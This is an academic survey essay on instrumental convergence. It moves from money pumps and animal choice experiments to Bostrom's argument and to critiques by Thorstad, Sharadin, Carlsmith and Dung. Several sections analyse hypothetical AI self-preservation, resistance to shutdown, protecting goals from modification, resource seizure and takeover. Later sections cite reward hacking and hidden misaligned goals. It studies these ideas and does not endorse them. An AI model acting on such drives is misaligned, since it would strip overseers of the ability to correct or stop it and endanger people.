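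If the trader takes the agent through the cycle ten times before the agent gets away, the loss is 30 instead of 3, or 0.3 a round, and the agent would do better to be consistent. But a less demanding defence might be better still. Suppose the agent stops trading with anyone who has sold it back the thing it started with, and remembering this uses up 0.01 a round. It then loses 0.04 a round in total and still has circular preferences.

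Traders who run money pumps also need inconsistent agents to exploit, so there may be fewer such traders when those agents are rare. If a share x of agents is inconsistent, and each meets a pump in x/10 of its rounds and loses 3 each time, its average loss per round is 0.3x. When x is one third, this equals the 0.1 an agent loses by being consistent. Inconsistent agents do worse above that share and better below it, so selection would reduce them to a third of the population but wouldn't eliminate them.

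Bostrom denies that Dutch books give agents a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency from their beliefs. An agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, has little to lose from a few incoherent beliefs. It may even benefit from them by saving effort or making a better impression on others. Bostrom is writing about beliefs, but the same reasoning applies to preferences. His argument for instrumental convergence evidently doesn't require perfectly coherent agents.

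Losses can also occur without a trader. An animal that preferred the second of three feeding grounds to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third might keep walking between them and use up energy on every lap. The animal could lose energy this way every day, so selection against such preferences should be much stronger than if only a trader could exploit them. Animals should therefore be fairly consistent about options they often meet, and less consistent about unfamiliar or unimportant ones.

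### When circular choices are best

Inconsistent choices can be the best ones for an animal. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* distinguishes cases where selection produces such choices only indirectly from cases where it may favour them directly.

In the University of Bristol paper *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston modelled a case in which selection directly favours inconsistent choosers. An animal in the model chooses between types of prey to gain energy as fast as possible over the long run. The result depends on the assumptions that the options available now indicate what will probably be available soon, and that at least one type of prey takes a different amount of time to handle than the others.

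Suppose, for example, that an animal could gain 4 units of energy per minute by looking for other food in a poor area, and 6 in a rich one. The value of a food is then its energy minus the energy the animal could have gained in the time it spends on that food.

| Food | Energy | Minutes | Value in a poor area | Value in a rich area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
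| C | 8 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose also that A and C appear together only in rich areas, while the other pairs appear only in poor ones. The animal should then take A over B and B over C, but C over A. When it sees A and C together, better food is probably nearby, so it should eat C, the quick snack, and move on.

The model also shows why an inferior option can change which of the other options is the better choice. A small property developer who renovates one house at a time might prefer house B to house A when only those two are for sale. If a third, inferior house, C, is also for sale, A can become the better purchase, because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate and the developer has to think about what to buy next.

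In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the economist Herbert Gintis says the model is well done but not surprising. He thinks the choices only seem to violate transitivity, because there are more than three options once you count the chances of each food appearing or disappearing. In the example above, A in a poor area is a different option from A in a rich one. Shah used the same kind of redescription for the money pump, but here there is independent evidence for it, because the animal gains more energy by choosing this way.

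The animal in the model is therefore consistent about its long-run rate of energy gain but not about individual foods. An experimenter could still use it as a money pump by offering pairs of foods that no longer indicated anything about its surroundings. But if few of its ancestors faced such offers, there would have been little selection against this vulnerability.

The behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty suggests a related explanation for some strange experimental results. Wild animals seldom see all their options at once, so they have evolved to decide whether to eat what is in front of them or keep looking. An experimenter who offers two foods side by side is giving them an unusual kind of choice.

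### How consistent animals are

Gray jays, honeybees and hummingbirds sometimes change their choice between two options when a third is present, Nature News reports. Circular preferences are harder to find. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that roundworms preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to that of isoamyl alcohol, and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers ruled out that individual worms had consistent but different rankings, which could have produced a circle in the same way as the votes on Bales's company board. But they had to adjust the doses to find a combination that reliably gave this result, so the experiment shows that circular preferences are possible in worms but not that they are common.

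*The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* finds that the same species chose consistently in another experiment, as if the worms were maximising a utility function. This test was stricter than most because it varied the amounts of food as well as the types. Choices between pairs of single items can't show whether an animal prefers more of a good thing to less.

Male fruit flies choose mates consistently. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) offered males a choice between females from different inbred strains. The males' choices formed a single ranking of ten strains, with no cycles, and choosing this way gave them more offspring. The ranking largely held when the researchers impaired the flies' sight or their ability to detect chemical cues. Mate choice directly affects reproduction, so selection should penalise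 inconsistency most in choices of this kind.

*Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* found no violations of transitivity when mice chose between options that differed in volume or probability. If the mice were using a consistent scale, they should also have been better at telling apart options that were further apart on it. They were better with the widest differences than with intermediate ones in seven of eight comparisons, but only two of those seven results were statistically significant.

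Consistency can also vary with an animal's needs. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, monkeys chose between pairs of foods such as apple, sweet potato and white bread. One monkey, Ada, made several circular sets of choices when she was full. This fits the idea that animals are more consistent when more is at stake, but she may have been choosing almost at random because she didn't care. Tossing a coin to choose between each pair of three foods would produce a circle a quarter of the time.

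An animal's condition can also make its preferences look circular when they are not. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that an option's value depends partly on the chooser's state. A bird that is hungrier in one test than in another may choose differently without being inconsistent.

Birnbaum (2021) reduced the problem of random choices by giving 22 people each choice 60 times, over 30 sessions. Most people's choices were consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least part of the time. The choices came from an earlier study designed to detect people who pick whichever option is more likely to give the better result. That rule can produce circular preferences, even though it sounds sensible. Suppose gamble A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7, with each gamble's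 three payoffs equally likely. All three pay 5 on average. If the gambles are drawn independently, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

Such circles seem fairly rare. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites an analysis of many human and animal data sets that found relatively few violations of transitivity. This is roughly what we would expect if selection usually removes harmful circles, but it doesn't show that selection favors consistency for its own sake. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* argues that choices that look irrational can be adaptive, because "natural selection does not operate under principles of coherence".

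These experiments also test consistency within only one kind of choice, such as between foods, smells or mates. A global maximiser would have to be consistent across different kinds of choice as well. A male fly whose preferences among ten kinds of female contain no cycles may still have no fixed rate at which it would trade a mate for a meal.

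## Bostrom's argument and his five instrumental values

Bostrom's argument requires only an agent with a final goal and enough intelligence to find ways of achieving it. The agent doesn't need perfectly consistent preferences or a history of natural selection. Bostrom wanted to predict the behaviour of a superintelligence, a mind that reasons far better than any human. If its designers were skilled enough, we could expect it to pursue the goal they gave it, and if it were a copy of a human brain, it might keep that person's motives. Instrumental convergence offers a way to predict its behaviour when we know almost nothing about what it wants.

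*Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares agents with different goals to drivers with different destinations, almost all of whom have to stop for fuel. In an essay for the IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher John Danaher compares convergent means to what Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks" in evolution. Eyesight is a good trick because it helps in so many environments that unrelated lineages have evolved it.

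### The argument step by step

Bostrom's 2012 paper and chapters 7 and 8 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) together give roughly this argument:

1. Almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis.
2. So a superintelligence need not care about people, and a simple goal such as calculating pi would probably be easier to build into it than human values.
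3. Some means would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
4. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise such means and use them.
5. So a superintelligence would probably pursue those means, whatever its final goal. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
6. The first superintelligence could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough power to do as it likes despite any opposition.
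7. People are made of useful matter, they use resources that the machine could use for something else, and they might try to stop it.
8. So unless somebody manages to give the machine suitable goals, the likely result is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

The 2012 paper reaches a milder conclusion, that we can't assume a machine calculating pi would leave us alone. Bostrom adds in a footnote that humans might be threats to it and "certainly constitute physical resources". The book adds the decisive strategic advantage to the argument and calls catastrophe the "default outcome". Readers differ on how strong a claim that is. Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs it as the claim that catastrophe is a plausible default. An outline in Quillette (2024) presents doom as very likely and includes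 the premise that a rapid "intelligence explosion" would put the first superintelligence far ahead of everyone else.

The last step requires much more than the observation that some means are widely useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish a version strong enough to support that step.

Good behaviour by the machine would not refute the argument, because cooperation can also be a means to its final goal. Suppose a machine that wants to calculate digits of pi expects to calculate 10 trillion if it cooperates with people and 9 trillion if it fights them, so it cooperates. If it later gains better weapons and expects 50 trillion from fighting and still 10 trillion from cooperating, it will fight, even though its final goal hasn't changed. Bostrom concludes that it is dangerous to rely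 on instrumental reasons to keep a superintelligence safe.

### What Bostrom took from Omohundro

Most of the means on Bostrom's list come from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm unless its designers took care to prevent it. Such a system would try to protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. It would also guard its utility function, and whatever it used to measure its success, against modification. Omohundro's "drives" are tendencies that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them.

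Bostrom kept Omohundro's underlying idea but dropped the word "drive" and limited the scope. Omohundro wrote about advanced AI systems in general, while Bostrom made predictions about "many" intelligent agents across "a wide range" of final goals and situations. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since Omohundro also discussed exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions.

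Bostrom's argument also works without Omohundro's claim that advanced systems will come to maximise expected utility.

### Whether any intelligence can have any goal

A common objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also be clever enough to see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong. Bostrom's main reply relies on his narrow definition of intelligence. A machine could be very good at planning but lack whatever else it takes to appreciate moral truths. It could also understand those truths perfectly but have some other desire that overrides them.

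Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pain unless it will happen on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick next Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning how to get what he wants.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that the man could plan so well. He uses Sharon Street's version of the character, Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to arrange in advance to be forced to go, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks Hortense in effect changes her final goals twice a week. By Bostrom's own standards she is choosing her means badly, because one of his five values is keeping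 one's goals stable. But this problem seems to come from having goals that depend on the day of the week, and a machine that wanted paperclips every day would not have it.

Petersen's other argument starts from how vague most goals are. Someone who tells a machine to maximise paperclips hasn't said whether staples count, or clips too flimsy to hold paper, or clips in a simulated world. If a clip only counts when it has some chance of being useful, the machine has a reason to leave some paper and people around. Nobody could write down all the answers in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is. Petersen thinks it would do this by looking for the interpretation that best fits its other goals and beliefs, much as people work out what they want from life. This reasoning could lead it to ethics.

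It could also lead elsewhere. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's reply to a similar argument, that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could want to maximise suffering. And some goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, leave little to interpret.

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines four lines of criticism:

- Some goals refer to the agent's own mind, and these can undermine themselves. Bostrom accepts that an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.
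- The physicist Max Tegmark has asked whether a goal would still make sense once a machine understood physics much better than its designers. A machine that wants to save souls has a problem if it finds there are none. Bostrom's view is that an agent might translate its old goal into its new picture of the world.
- If there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence might discover them and act on them.
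- Human motives are messy and don't divide neatly into final goals and means, so the motives of a machine might not either.

Häggström found these criticisms "far from conclusive", but thought they justified some caution about predictions based on the theory. He also called the theory the only framework then available for making such predictions.

The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. Bostrom says it doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal we choose. It also doesn't imply that every possible goal is equally likely, so even if it is true, it can't show by itself that a dangerous goal is probable.

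### Self-preservation

An agent whose goal extends into the future will often have a reason to stay in existence so that it can keep acting on that goal, even if it places no value on its own survival.

The reason is only as strong as the difference the agent's survival would make. Suppose a program wants a bridge built. If its operators switch it off, there is a 90% chance that engineers will finish the bridge, and if it keeps running, the chance is 95%. It could stop the operators from switching it off, but there is a 10% chance that they would then cancel the whole project. Resisting would give it a 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% chance of getting its bridge, so it does better to let them switch it off. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this section.)

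A program whose only aim is to answer the current question has no reason to survive once it has answered. One that can copy itself may not care what happens to any particular copy. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* also mentions that if two AIs have the same goal, the weaker one might destroy itself so that the stronger one can take control.

Bostrom's formal statement of the thesis refers to "the agent's goal" in the singular, but most agents we know of have several. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that this leaves a gap in his argument. A delivery robot might want to deliver parcels and also want to stop when its operator tells it to. Staying switched on would help it deliver parcels, but might not help it achieve its goals overall. To predict what the robot will do, we need to know its goals and how much weight it gives each one. Heylighen objects more broadly that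 these scenarios picture an agent with one overriding goal that determines all its other aims. He thinks an agent obsessed with one goal would be confined to a narrow niche, and that having many values is part of what makes intelligence adaptable.

Bostrom's defenders can restate the thesis for sets of goals. A woman who wants to paint, raise her children and cure malaria has more reasons to stay alive than one who only wants to paint. Adding goals weakens the case for self-preservation only if some of the new goals conflict with it, as the robot's wish to obey does. So the objection shows that we can't ignore the contents of an agent's goals, as the thesis was supposed to let us do, though it doesn't show that agents with many goals would be indifferent to survival.

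### Goal-content integrity

"Goal-content integrity" is Bostrom's name for keeping one's final goals unchanged. An agent whose final goal is to make paperclips will probably make more of them next year if it still has that goal, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing it. This applies only to final goals, because an intelligent agent will drop an instrumental goal as soon as it finds a better way to achieve its final goals. Bostrom thinks this value is even more fundamental than survival for software agents, which might swap bodies, memories and skills while still pursuing the same final goals.

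Bostrom also describes several reasons an agent might deliberately change its final goals. It might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would trust it. Others might reward it for wanting something else. It might already have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. It might also delete part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never matter.

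Danaher's IEET essay questions the example about trust, arguing that an agent that wanted a deal would surely only pretend to change its goals. But Bostrom's example assumes that other agents can check what the agent wants, in which case pretending wouldn't work. Danaher also worries that if final goals are this easy to change, Bostrom can't assume elsewhere that they are stable and overwhelming.

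Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day, she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. According to Southan and colleagues, she never failed to take a means required by a goal she had at the time, because she worked towards the blue wall while she wanted it and no longer wanted it when she stopped.

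They distinguish choosing good means from choosing good ends. To say that Marian had good reasons to want a blue wall and shouldn't have given it up is to make a judgement about ends. Bostrom's thesis is about means, and he wants it to apply to agents with absurd ends.

The obvious reply is that Marian made her mistake on the first day, when she decided not to press the button even though she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one without pressing it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that you can be rational about means and still set yourself up to fail at a goal you will no longer have when the failure comes. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* responds that Marian was irrational because she didn't take a necessary means to her goal while she had it, namely keeping the goal, and not because she later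 failed to achieve it.

Other commenters traced the disagreement to two ways of scoring a plan. If s_t is the state of the world at time t and V_t is the agent's goal at that time, the agent could maximise either of these totals:

- V₀(s₀) + V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …, which judges the whole future by the goal it has now
- V₀(s₀) + V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …, which judges each moment by the goal it has at that moment

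Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips a day or bake 10 cakes a day. It could also rewrite itself tonight so that it wants the sky to exist and scores 1,000 for every day the sky exists.

| Plan for two days | Judged by today's goal | Judged by each day's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep wanting paperclips | 20 | 20 |
| Switch to cakes tonight | 10 | 20 |
| Switch to the sky tonight | 10 | 1,010 |

A machine that judges the future by its current goal will keep that goal. One that judges each day by that day's goal has no reason to resist switching to cakes, and would prefer a goal that is already met. One commenter thought this second kind of agent very strange and expected people to build the first kind, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building useful AI that works differently.

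Southan accepted in the same discussion that this might well be true, and that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it. The paper claims only that an agent that abandons its goal isn't being irrational about means. Southan argues that predicting the first kind of agent relies on an assumption about what future AIs will be like, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis was supposed to apply even to very alien minds.

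The timing problem therefore weakens Bostrom's argument only to a limited extent. Marian is goal-directed about the wall when she picks up a brush, but not when she decides about the button. Bostrom has to make the extra assumption that an agent's goal also governs its decisions about its own goals. This is natural to assume of a capable planner, and he says only that such agents are likely to protect their goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* also finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would have some bias towards keeping them.

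### Cognitive enhancement

Better reasoning leads to better decisions, so most agents have some use for more intelligence and knowledge. Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves the expected result of the best decision. If a miner knows that one of two hills contains ore worth 10 but has to guess which, she can expect to get 5. A survey that identifies the right hill raises this to 10, so she should pay up to 5 for it. A survey of a third hill, where she would never dig, is worth nothing to her.

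Bostrom accepts that many agents would stop well short of perfect knowledge. Learning takes time, effort and storage, and an agent that can get reliable expert advice may not need to know much itself. Some agents may also want to remain ignorant of certain facts. His example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

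Despite these exceptions, Bostrom argues that the prediction becomes strong in a special case. An agent that has more or less unlimited goals and could become the first superintelligence would value cognitive enhancement very highly, because a little more intelligence now could give it control over the whole future. It would still have a reason to be careful, since rebuilding its own mind might change its goals. It could begin with safer improvements, such as gathering information, until it knew how to make the riskier ones without changing its goals.

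### Technological perfection

Bostrom uses "better technology" to mean a more efficient way to turn inputs into whatever the agent values. It might be an algorithm that lets a program run faster on the same computer, or a method that lets an agent build things with less material and energy.

New technology also has drawbacks, such as the effort of learning to use it and fitting it in with existing equipment. And what counts as an improvement depends on who is judging. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but they made handloom weavers' skills obsolete, so the weavers who opposed them may have been right.

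This risks making the claim trivial. If a technology counts as better only when it serves the agent's goals on balance, the agent has a reason to want it by definition. The claim has more content when applied to a singleton, because Bostrom can then name technologies that he thinks would serve an extremely wide range of goals, such as molecular manufacturing and von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. A singleton could also ignore some ordinary reasons for developing technology, such as arms races. It might even avoid a technology that could threaten its own stability, much as a world government might not want to make rebellion easier.

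### Resource acquisition

People often acquire far more than they need, largely for status, friends and influence. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would also want more than the computing power needed to run its mind, even if it had no social life. With mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any purpose, and the machine could always use more of them for extra computing, backups and defences.

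Colonisation would also take very few resources. Once a singleton had built and launched one successful self-copying probe, it could colonise much of the observable universe without committing any more, provided that nobody else was there. Even a machine whose goals concerned only its home planet could use materials from distant stars to protect that planet and work out how best to use it.

Bostrom argues that an impatient agent, which cares less about the distant future, may still keep launching probes, because it discounts the resources it will spend in the future as well as those it will gain. If a probe launched in a million years will use 2 units of resources and bring in 3 soon afterwards, an agent that discounts everything at that date to a thousandth of its value compares 0.002 with 0.003, and still prefers to launch it.

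A modest goal might not limit the machine either. Bostrom imagines one whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that there are 32 and that they all meet the specifications, so it can keep using more resources to check and to correct any mistakes it finds.

Suppose the machine begins with a 1% chance of having made a mistake, and each round of checking removes nine tenths of the remaining risk. The first round raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09, the third by 0.009, and so on. The gains never reach zero, so if the machine loses nothing by checking, it will never stop. But if each round is as bad for it as a 0.01-point drop in its chance of success, it will stop after two.

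Bostrom includes the condition that the machine keeps testing only if it has no other option with higher expected utility. Almost anything else it cared about, even slightly, could provide such an option. But this would make people safe only if the other option was harmless, and a machine that stopped checking paperclips to calculate pi might want just as many resources. A designer could also give the machine a different kind of goal, such as being 99% sure that there are 32 paperclips, and it would then have no reason to check at all.

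Bostrom limits the prediction further. An agent may not find expansion worthwhile if gathering resources, or turning them into something useful, takes too much effort. If rivals of similar power have already claimed everything within reach, a latecomer may have nowhere to expand. A superintelligence that only suspects it has powerful rivals still has to consider how they would respond. Bostrom says we don't fully understand how this would affect any of the five values, and that it may call for important qualifications.

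### What it means to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom's conclusion depends on overlooking the difference between needing some of a resource and seeking as much of it as possible. Drivers need fuel, for example, but they don't try to buy all the fuel in the world. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. If you want to stay dry, you have a reason to put up an umbrella, unless it is full of holes. Bostrom's argument therefore requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, and whether it does depends on what "promote" means.

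The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but then we have to say more likely than what. Sharadin shows that the simple answers fail, using a job applicant called Artie:

- *More likely than if he did nothing.* Suppose Artie will get the job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing is then the one way to promote his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.
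- *More likely than if he didn't do that particular thing.* Suppose an email to either the chair or the dean would get him the job, and he will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair guarantees success, but on this account it doesn't promote his goal.
- *More likely than it was just before.* Artie now has the job and wants tenure. He has a 95% chance if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he never publishes. He is 88% likely to publish regularly, 10% likely to publish sporadically and 2% likely not to publish, so his overall chance is about 91%. Publishing sporadically would lower this to 75%, so on this account it counts against his goal, even though it is a decent way to get tenure.

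Sharadin's solution is to compare one action with another. Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

For Bostrom's argument, we therefore have to ask what the machine would do instead of acquiring extreme resources. Extreme resources are better than none for almost any goal, but that isn't alarming unless those are the only options, just as it isn't alarming that Brett has more reason to eat people than to eat poison. It would be alarming if extreme resources were better than moderate ones for almost any goal, but Sharadin says they aren't. If he wants to buy a stick of gum, a dollar is as good as a million. If he wants to be middle class, a million might be worse.

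Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to the goal. If Sia wants to count all the sand on a beach, each grain she counts does this, but owning a galaxy doesn't, because her goal is only about counting. This account blocks Bostrom's conclusion, but it would also block many ordinary ones. Buying a brush doesn't make a wall any bluer, yet somebody who wants a blue wall has a reason to buy one. Sharadin notes that supporters of this account usually combine it with one based on probability, which leads back to the comparison between actions.

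Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips suggests how he might answer the gum example. A million dollars could buy a spare stick, a guard for the shop and a second opinion on whether it was really gum, which might very slightly raise the chance of success. But Sharadin thinks any such reason to acquire resources is probably very weak. A reason that weak would affect what the machine did only if acquiring the resources had almost no downside, which is the condition Bostrom attached to his own example.

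The argument is stronger for open-ended goals such as calculating pi, where more resources always allow more progress. Sharadin replies that Bostrom claimed to know nothing about the machine's goals, so he would have to show that open-ended goals are likely, and he hasn't. Sharadin also distinguishes *having* extreme resources from *trying to get* them. He would happily own many millions of dollars, but would rather not spend his life pursuing them.

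Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of reaching some target with moderate resources and a 99% chance with extreme ones, but trying to get extreme resources carries a 20% risk of a war that would make it fail. Its chance of success if it tries is 0.8 × 99%, or about 79%, so it should choose moderate resources. With a decisive strategic advantage, it would run almost no risk of losing a war, and the extra resources would be worth taking.

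## From what would be useful to what an agent will pursue

Bostrom moves from the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of goals to the prediction that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them, and he links the two with the word "implying". Thorstad argues that the prediction doesn't follow, and that even if it did, it would be too weak to show that AI threatens humanity. He separates three claims:

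- **Goal Realization:** several things, such as survival and resources, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

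Thorstad has many goals that money would serve, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally bend these scruples, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large gain. He does pursue money to some degree, since he wants his salary every month. Far fewer people rob banks than work for a salary, and very few try to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they would expect to fail, but also because most people find world domination unappealing.

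Sharadin objected that extreme resources often wouldn't help with a goal any more than moderate ones would. Thorstad accepts that the bank's money would help him, but his other values stop him from taking it.

According to Thorstad, many later writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone, then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows. Some defenders of the idea acknowledge the gap. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that a capable AI with almost any goals has a reason to weaken people's power to overrule it, but accepts that we can't predict that it will do so from an incentive of unknown strength.

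### From power-seeking to catastrophe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to cover the whole distance in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are very capable, make plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
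3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

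Carlsmith asks how likely each premise is if the ones before it are true. Someone who answered 80% for each of the six premises would put the chance that all are true at 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so a person can find each step likely and still doubt the conclusion.

Carlsmith's argument relies less than Bostrom's on a sudden leap in ability or on a single system dominating the world. But Thorstad finds that two of his premises depend on instrumental convergence. Carlsmith supports the third by arguing that it's hard to find useful goals that power wouldn't help with, and the fourth by arguing that power helps agents with many different goals. The fifth premise also needs its own defence. Adam Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that even if AI systems seized vast amounts of power, it would take a further argument to show that humans would be disempowered as a result.

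The philosopher Leonard Dung makes a similar argument about the period up to 2100, and he explains more explicitly why an AI would pursue what is useful to it. He argues that an AI that optimises for its final goals will try to get something if it believes that it can, that having it would help, and that it would give up relatively little by trying. Dung thinks that disempowering humanity would meet these conditions for most misaligned goals once an AI was capable enough, because it would remove people who might interfere and free the resources they use. He compares this with how people reduced the number of gorillas. They did it because they wanted land to live on and zoos to take their children to, and nobody had fewer gorillas as a final goal.

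Dung's conditions do lead to Goal Pursuit, as long as the costs include everything the agent cares about. Even if Thorstad could rob the bank without losing money or going to prison, the robbery would still be very bad by his own values. Dung agrees that people who care about the rest of humanity wouldn't try to disempower it, which is why he restricts his claim to misaligned AI. So we need to know how misaligned an AI must be for the claim to be true of it.

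### How misaligned a dangerous agent would have to be

Thorstad reconstructs an "argument from misalignment" from Carlsmith, Dung, and a paper by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. Its premises are that people will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would probably pursue certain things far enough to disempower humanity. Its conclusion is that a wide range of agents would probably do so.

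These writers define misalignment in different ways. Ngo and Bales call a goal misaligned if it is undesirable from a human perspective. Carlsmith uses the word for unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Dung calls a system misaligned if its goals differ from those its designers wanted. Thorstad mainly discusses goals, and points out that an AI would count as misaligned if it cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. It's easy to believe that companies will deploy agents that are misaligned to that extent, but there is no reason to think such agents would overthrow anybody.

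The argument therefore requires a much stronger kind of misalignment, and Thorstad suggests two ways to understand it. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", the agent values something else so highly that an achievable amount of that thing outweighs the harm.

Suppose that an AI values each extra unit of computing power at 1 and counts human disempowerment as a loss of 1,000. (All the numbers in this section are invented.) It wouldn't take over to gain 200 units. It would if it counted the loss as only 10, which would be underweighting. It would also take over if it still counted the loss as 1,000 but new technology raised the gain to 5,000 units, which would be swamping. In the swamping case, the AI's values are the same before and after the new technology arrives, so people could have inferred little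 from its earlier restraint about what it would do later. But if the total value it placed on computing power could never exceed 500, no technology would make a takeover worthwhile.

People who expect strong misalignment often point out that it is hard to reward an AI for exactly what we want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs at once. In a real experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

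An agent may also learn a goal that works well in training but badly elsewhere. One agent learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys themselves, and when there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop down trees as fast as possible in a place with many trees, and then deforested places with fewer. People may not notice such goals, especially if the agent has a reason to hide them.

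Thorstad accepts that all this will happen to some degree, but denies that anyone has shown it would go as far as underweighting or swamping. Russell's machine makes sense if people have to write its goal as a simple formula, but language models already understand instructions much better than that. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. He asked if it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. Its answer was no, because the point was to save lives and end suffering. It also rejected hoarding keys. Thorstad adds that many of the standard examples involve very simple systems, and that such mistakes should become rarer as AI systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of situations.

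### What Thorstad's critics can say

GPT-4o's answers show that it can recognise a terrible plan and explain what is wrong with it. But Dung, like Bostrom, thinks that an AI could be very good at moral reasoning and still have no motive to act on it. Thorstad himself observes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain little by announcing it. A harmless model and a dangerous one could therefore give the same answers, so models' actions are better evidence of what they will pursue than their answers are.

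Critics can also doubt that better training corrects an AI's goals as reliably as it corrects its understanding. Yudkowsky argues that false beliefs get corrected because they lead to bad predictions, but that a goal won't be corrected if it happens to produce good results in every training case. An AI that wanted to please its supervisors might do as well in training as one that wanted to help them. Training in more situations would expose some of these differences, as Thorstad expects. But it's hard to include a situation in which the AI really could take over, and Dung points out that if it did, people couldn't correct the mistake afterwards.

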